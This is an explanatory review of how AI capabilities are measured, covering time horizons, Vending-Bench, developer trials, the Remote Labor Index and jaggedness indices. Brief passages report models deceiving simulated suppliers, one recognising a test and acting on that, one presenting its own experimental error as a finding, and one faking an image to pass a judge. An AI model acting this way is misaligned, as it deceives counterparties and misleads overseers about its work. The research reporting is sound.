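Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did control the length of the task. They began with the arithmetic of compounding errors, in which a model with accuracy p per step completes H steps with probability p^H. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance (s = 0.5) of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the possible task ten times longer. Progress can therefore seem to stall on short tests while agents rapidly get better at long tasks.

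The same arithmetic magnifies differences between subjects. A model that was 99.9% accurate per step in programming and 99% in bookkeeping would seem about equally good at both on short questions, but it could complete programming jobs ten times as long as its bookkeeping jobs.

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge to test whether accuracy per step stays constant. The model received a list pairing five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it received one word and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. They tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and required them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

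All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, a horizon of 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95%, so accuracy must have fallen after the first turn.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it already contained mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the invented history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, even for these models. A likely explanation is that models trained to continue text also continue a pattern of mistakes.

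With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models did not show this effect. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. But the software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked through each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, so part of the improvement may come from the software rather than from reasoning.

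A second test measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than a few, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, managed more than 100. Other reasoning models managed 120 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 432 (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 2,176 (GPT-5). A spreadsheet could do this task perfectly, whereas real jobs involve choices and chances to correct mistakes. A model that fails this test will probably have trouble with long tasks, but success does not show that it can do them.

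METR's transcripts suggest a similar change in real software tasks. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 runs, while o1 did so in only 2. o1 most often failed by giving up too early, which happened in 16 runs. The two sets are not fully comparable, because o1 solved more tasks and its failures came from harder tasks.

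### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a simulated business to test whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal when no single step is difficult. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Andon Labs, the company that built the test, gave each model five runs of up to 2,000 messages each. A model could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up.

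Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average net worth of $2,218. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and GPT-4o $335. One person who worked at the task for five hours finished with $844. In its best run, Sonnet tracked average daily sales and identified that weekends were busier. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476.

The failures often began with a small mistake. In Sonnet's shortest run, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and then could not stock the machine. It wrongly concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when a model's visible history filled up, so lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

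The second version of the test runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It scores only the final bank balance, so its results are not comparable with the first version's. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. GPT-6 Astra's average was about a quarter of that, although nobody has reported a person earning that much.

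Newer models do not always score higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had an average balance of $9,235, less than its predecessor Opus 5, whose average had a margin of error of about $2,100. All three new models deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A model's balance therefore partly reflects its willingness to cheat.

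In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item based on an Andon Labs post, the model recognised the test and recalled details of the paper that describes it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its rank may therefore reflect its tendency to treat events as part of a test as much as its business ability.

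Andon Labs has since tested agents with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five online businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but made no sales. Few new businesses make a profit in three days, so the losses are weak evidence of how these models would do over a year.

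### Objections to the time horizon

The time horizon depends on whom METR times. On repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict. A task that METR counts as one hour may take an experienced maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, so an employer comparing an agent with experienced staff can expect a much shorter horizon.

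Human time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model. METR's curve is based on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted METR's later data, from 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model therefore needs to improve much less to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

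This finding mainly changes the estimates for models of the GPT-4 period, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. The fits for the strongest models barely change, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. In other fields, the link between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for models can be much weaker. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's use of the method on video-understanding tasks, where human time predicted little about whether a model would succeed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to a set of mathematical programming problems, likewise treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark. We can't infer anything definite about accounting or law from a 16-hour horizon in software.

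Long tasks are also scarce. In the original set of 170 tasks, 66 took 30 seconds or less, and none took longer than 30 hours. Once a model's horizon reaches 16 hours, few tasks are long enough to show where its success rate falls below half. If there were ten such tasks and the model solved five, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The human times are uncertain too, since experts estimated 29% of those in the later set. METR stopped adding models to its original graph after Claude Mythos in May 2026, and by November it was reporting results on new, harder tasks.

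Kwa and colleagues acknowledge wide margins of error for individual models. They are more confident in the doubling time, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift every model's horizon in the same direction. Small differences between two models' horizons therefore mean little, but these errors are far too small to explain the growth in horizons from seconds to hours.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each has clear instructions and an automatic score, and the agent does not deal with other agents or tight limits on resources. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as surroundings that change while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones. The measured horizon is therefore probably too long for ordinary work, even if its rate of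 growth is about right. But because all the tasks were scored automatically, the comparison leaves out jobs in which a person must decide whether the result is good enough to use.

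## Passing tests and doing usable work, from July 2025

METR had meanwhile begun to study such jobs with professional programmers, whose code has to satisfy other people as well as an automatic check.

### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools made 16 programmers faster at their normal work between February and June 2025. The programmers contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had worked on those projects for an average of five years.

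The developers listed 246 real bugs and features and estimated how long each would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task, so they could not distort the comparison by saving AI for the easy ones. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

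METR measured the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The AI tools increased the time the developers needed by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Among outside experts, economists had forecast a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

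Developers never see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, with AI or without it, which may be why their impressions were so far off. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, but many of these were particular to the setting. The developers knew their projects very well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The trial is therefore poor evidence about beginners or new projects, but much stronger evidence that people cannot judge AI's usefulness from how fast the work feels.

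### Why the follow-up was hard to read

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that when AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new recruits 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

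By then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

An invented example shows how this hides a speedup. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't affect the other six. AI would save two hours in ten, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving would be only half an hour in seven, or 7%.

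METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of its size. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The slowdown found in early 2025 is not a reliable estimate of the effect of current tools, and no trial has yet produced one.

Other ways of measuring have their own problems. METR (2026) turned to surveys in May, but warned that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. Companies can also collect data automatically from the software their programmers use. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes such data from the company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had risen several times faster. Without a randomised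 comparison, we can't tell how much of this AI caused, but the data fit a pattern in which programmers using AI spend less time writing code and more time checking it.

### Code that passes its tests and still needs work

METR suspected that automatic scoring partly explained why models did well on benchmarks but did not speed up the developers in its first trial. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The developers who maintain those projects had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model attempted each task alone, without seeing the original developer's tests.

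Its code passed those tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be added to the project without changes. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three broke the project's rules on formatting or data types, and two had other faults, such as being hard to maintain. One of the four did not do its main job correctly, even though it had passed every test.

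METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each passing solution usable, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job, so the model had done a useful part of the work. But four solutions are a very small sample. If half of all passing solutions were good enough to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time.

In a larger study published in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three other projects review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, the set of repairs to real software. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. Some of this disagreement with the earlier decisions is evidently a matter of taste, so METR divided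 each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the adjusted approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. The reasons for rejection varied by model. The maintainers approved only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of Opus 4's failures were only in code quality, where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

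This looks more like a delay than a fixed limit. Test scores may have risen about 10 points a year faster than approval rates, but the difference largely disappears if we count only models that were the best available when they came out. METR also gave the agents a single attempt, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments. It expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. We would expect this gap if laboratories reward models for passing tests, since a test of whether a function works doesn't check whether it is documented. But a model could also fail in this way because nobody gave it the project's rules.

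### Real freelance projects

Automatic checks are easiest to write for software. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of computer work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, mostly from experienced freelancers who had completed them for pay. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, music and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

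An agent receives the client's brief and the same input files as the freelancer. Three people compare its result with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most of them judge the agent's work to be at least as good, and good enough for a reasonable client to accept. The index leaves out jobs that require teamwork or conversation with the client, so even a score of 100% would not mean that an agent could do all remote work.

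In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' results, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some results had several of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost everything failed. Two people who each approved a random 2.5% of the results would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

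### From 2.5% to 41.3%

By July 2026 the scores had risen sharply. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, compared with a previous record of 4.2%. An earlier figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news item, Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining projects.

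Better models account for only part of the increase. For the July tests, the Center gave each agent a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same set-up, so the model mattered too, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had only $50.

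In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score means it completed about 99 of the 240 projects, compared with six a little over a year earlier. In his review of the model, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a large and important gain, but notes that Opus 5.5 kept its lead over Fable 5.2 on two other tests in which a judge assesses finished work.

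AI succeeded so rarely in 2025 that separate success rates for 23 categories of work would have meant little. The examples from both rounds still show large differences between kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Agents of October 2025 | Models of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Matched professionals on several editing and mixing jobs | Still could not transcribe music |
| Logos and digital art | Produced some acceptable logos and advertisements | Finished in minutes some art that takes a person hours |
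| Code and data charts | Did well on interactive charts | Finished in minutes some coding that takes a person hours |
| Animation | Delivered videos that were far too short | Made smoother videos, better matched to the sound, but the published example was not good enough to accept |
| Architecture | Drew plans that did not match the client's sketches | Drew more accurate plans, but the published example was not good enough to accept |
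| Games | Built working games with poor graphics | Still could not playtest a real-time game |

### Is weak practical work a lasting trait?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that people keep clear and lasting advantages over AI, including in long tasks that must be done reliably. Much of its evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, including agents that completed about 30% of the tasks in a simulated software company and the breakdowns in the first version of Vending-Bench. The paper also concedes that the human advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

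The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index grew sixteenfold in about a year, which is strong evidence against the idea that models are permanently bad at practical work. The increase doesn't establish whether practical work will keep lagging behind mathematics, where models were also improving quickly, or why the rate rose. The Center keeps 230 of the 240 projects private, which makes it hard for a laboratory to train on the test itself, but a laboratory could still pay freelancers for similar projects and train on those.

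The rise was probably less sudden than the scores suggest. A client rejects a project if one important part is wrong. If every project had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 69% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects, and a model that met each one 91.5% of the time would complete about 41%. Real requirements are neither equally hard nor independent, but the example shows how steady improvement on individual requirements can barely change the completion rate at first and then raise it quickly. Direct comparisons between agents fit this account. In 2025, when nearly all projects failed, Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators already tended to find newer models' attempts closer to acceptable than older models' attempts.

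Project length was not the main obstacle either. In the July results, success rates were, if anything, slightly higher for projects that took people longer. This may be because long projects are more common in fields that suit the models, such as coding. Still, METR's time horizon works well within software but is of little use for predicting which freelance projects an agent can complete.

### What the remaining failures have in common

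Similar failures appear in ordinary office work. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A person who handed in any of these results would have had to revise it or start again. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that these newer models did not meet the employee standard either.

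The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but drew a chart too crowded to read easily.

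In many of these cases the agent produced plausible work but failed to detect its flaws. Mazeika and colleagues traced many freelance failures to agents that could not check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a design or trying out a game. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents overestimated their results, and that adding a separate critic helped. Poor vision and clumsy use of graphical programs explain part of the problem, but they don't explain why GPT-6 Astra misread its own experiment, which involved no pictures.

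AI judges make the same kind of mistake. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files and compared them with the professional's work, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. But it passed far more of the newer models' projects than human evaluators did: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model.

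This limits how laboratories can train models for such work. If no simple program can mark a floor plan, the obvious substitute is to have a model judge it, and METR suggested in 2025 that progress on work that is harder to check might depend on how good such judges are. The Center's judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its marks are somewhat useful. But a model trained on marks from a judge that misses fake pictures could learn to produce more of them.

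## Attempts to put a number on unevenness, October 2025 to January 2026

Time horizons, automation rates and olympiad marks each measure one kind of work in their own units, so we can't use them to measure how uneven a model is overall. That requires a list of abilities, a common scale for scoring them and a way to combine the scores. Researchers proposed several such methods in late 2025 and early 2026.

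### Ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores rise and fall together in people. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

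The score covers ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. The paper divides every domain into narrower abilities and gives example questions, so anyone can ask a model similar questions and mark the answers by hand. The results below are for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
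| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding an unfamiliar rule, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding a list in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
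| Visual processing | Noticing what is odd in a picture, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total doubled in two years, but the profile did not become more even. With each domain scored as a percentage, the standard deviation across the ten domains rose from 27 points for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was at the bottom of the scale in four domains and GPT-5 was at the top in two, and the scale cannot measure how far beyond those limits a model is.

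Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and some researchers have since treated the lack of memory as a cause of other weaknesses. Developers work around it by giving a model enormous amounts of text at the start of each session or connecting the model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", which hide a weakness without removing it.

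*A Bad Definition of AGI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that the zero results from the test's ban on external tools. The test still let GPT-5 write out a chain of thought, which also uses a strength (writing) to make up for a weakness (logic). The objection is partly fair, because the zero describes only the model without tools. An agent that can save notes and look them up, as the vending-machine agents could, might not score zero on the same questions.

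### The same ten scores, added up differently

An ordinary average lets a model make up for a missing ability by being excellent at something else. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the totals so that weak domains count for more. He used the generalised mean:

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s_1 to s_n are the domain scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores reduce the result more. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together). Fourati averaged the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowered GPT-4's total from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (the figure he took from the original paper) to 24%.

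These lower totals depend heavily on how Fourati treated zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one thousandth instead would have given about 31%. If GPT-5 had scored 30% for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen by only three points, but its geometric mean would have risen to about 55%. The calculation penalises missing abilities, as intended, but one uncertain score can determine most of the result.

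Fourati only recombined existing scores. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for their definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so we can't use the ten-domain score to judge whether later models became more even.

### Human tests and non-human test-takers

The main objection to this approach is that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Psychologists can use short puzzles to estimate a person's general ability because people's scores on them correlate with many other abilities, but that correlation holds at best within one species. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests, yet nobody concludes that they have human-level general intelligence.

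*Position* (2025), a paper against using human tests on AI, argues that we cannot interpret a model's score as we would a person's without first checking that the test's questions measure the same trait in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. For example, repeating a list of nonsense words strains a person's working memory, but a model can copy the list from its input.

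Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that no total can avoid arbitrary weights. They reason that there are countless possible goals and environments, and that for any formula that combines them into one number, another is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. For example, GPT-5's same ten scores give 58% under one formula and 24% under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, similarly notes that the human theory fixes the domains but lets researchers choose the weights, the memory conditions and how to combine the scores.

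Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their equal weights as one of many reasonable choices, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. The objection weakens the ten scores less than the total, provided we read each score as a result on certain tasks and not as evidence of a human-like faculty.

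### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Another approach is to look for abilities in the scores themselves, without assuming a theory of intelligence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, does this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

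The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data, and the rest looked like noise.

Models that scored high on the second component tended to be strong at agentic tasks, such as office work in a simulated company and operating a computer, and weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude and GPT-5 had the lowest.

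Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything at once, or they may have many separate abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Claudiness slightly favours separate abilities, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. This also fits the idea that laboratories produce the unevenness by choosing what to train for, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Many models also lacked scores on many of the tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the closest matches in the data, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

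The choice of models also affects how closely abilities appear to be related. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. It also warns that comparing models released many years apart inflates such figures. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything, so including both makes all abilities appear correlated.

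*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reduced this problem by analysing models from different periods separately. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% in the following six months, and 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. If the trend is real, reasoning training made models more different from one another. But the last group contained only four models, and unrelated scores from so few models would often produce a first component of about that size. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which removes the differences that the method relies on.

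### What a general factor can and cannot show

A strong general factor means that we can use a model's results on some benchmarks to predict roughly how it will rank on others, but the model can still be uneven. If three successive models score 40%, 60% and 80% in mathematics and 5%, 10% and 15% at reading clocks, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet every model is far worse at clocks than at mathematics, and the gap grows from 35 points to 65. Component analysis only compares models with one another, so it doesn't measure jaggedness, which is about how their abilities compare with people's.

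The ADeLe Team, which develops an alternative evaluation method, points out that component analysis also misses abilities that nearly all models have or nearly all lack, because these abilities don't help explain why some models score higher than others. Memory storage is an example, since a test on which every model scores zero adds nothing to any component. The team's own method defines 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each a question demands, and uses these ratings to predict whether a model will answer correctly.

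Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, as the clock example shows, though the team also considers these two claims inconsistent. Real profiles seem to follow a similar pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found that the systems had much the same relative strengths and weaknesses, at different overall levels. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities in most systems, and planning and keeping track of objects were among the weakest. This fits the view that unevenness comes from something the systems share, though the paper covers only one generation of models, and the shared cause could be similar training.

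People without specialist training do much better on abstract visual puzzles than on graduate-level science questions, where they score close to chance, while many models do better on the science questions. No single scale can therefore rank both groups correctly on both kinds of test, so *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimated four abilities for each person or model. In the data up to August 2026, the best models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts, but below individual experts on abstract puzzles. These results are provisional, because only 6% of the possible scores existed and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups somewhat differently.

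A general index can also rise quickly because of progress in only some areas. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including Epoch's general index and METR's time horizon, around when reasoning models arrived. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, perhaps because laboratories had not trained models for such conditions. However, there were few early results to compare with.

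### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

In January 2026 Morris and colleagues proposed measuring the spread of abilities directly. Their first step is to express each of a model's scores as a distance from the human average:

z′_i = max(−C, min(C, (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i))

Here x_i is the model's score on task i, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of people's scores on it. A z-score of 1 means the model scores one human standard deviation above the average person. The "max" and "min" keep the result between −C and C. Morris and colleagues use C = 3 as an example.

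The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these z-scores:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z′_i − z̄′)² )

N is the number of tasks, and z̄′ is the mean of the model's z-scores. J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it can't exceed C. With two tasks, J is half the difference between the two z-scores.

Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two Gemini models and two benchmarks, the 2025 AIME and ARC-AGI-1. The last row of the table adds a model that gets everything right.

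| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference between 1.99 and −1.02 is 3.01, and J is half of that, about 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference is 1.82, so J is 0.91. Morris and colleagues describe this fall as Gemini's capabilities becoming smoother, because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics. They use the example to illustrate the method and leave real measurements to later research.

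### Why the index can fall for the wrong reason

Gemini's lower J may only reflect saturation of the AIME. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already solved 88% of the AIME problems, while its score on the visual puzzles could still more than double. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.49 human standard deviations on the puzzles. For J to stay at 1.50, the model would have had to gain as much in mathematics, which would have required an AIME score of about 18.4, above the maximum of 15.

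Any model with perfect scores on both tests has a J of about 0.47, whether it can do nothing harder than the AIME or can also prove new theorems. The 0.47 is due entirely to the tests, because a perfect score is 2.5 standard deviations above the human average on the AIME but only 1.57 above it on the puzzles.

Models soon came close to this limit. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Testers can switch to harder benchmarks, as ARC Prize did with ARC-AGI-3, but values of J from before and after the switch cannot be compared.

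Clipping creates a second artificial ceiling. Suppose a model's true z-scores are 6 in mathematics and 3 in writing. Without clipping, J would be 1.5. With C = 3, both scores become 3 and J is 0, so a very uneven model is rated perfectly smooth. Morris and colleagues accept that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human level, such as the 99.9th percentile, or using a statistic less sensitive to extreme scores. Without such protection, one enormously superhuman score could dominate the index. But as models become stronger, a cut-off at a human level will remove more of their real peaks.

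Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), has a similar limit. It covers ten cognitive abilities and records the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each. A system that outperformed everyone on all ten would have a flat profile, even if it was barely ahead on one and far ahead on another.

### Which tasks, and which people?

J also depends on the number of tests of each ability. If we measured Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine mathematics tests, all with a z-score of 1.99, and one visual test with a z-score of −1.02, J would be 0.90 instead of 1.50. Adding mathematics tests would have lowered J as much as replacing the model with Gemini 3 Pro did.

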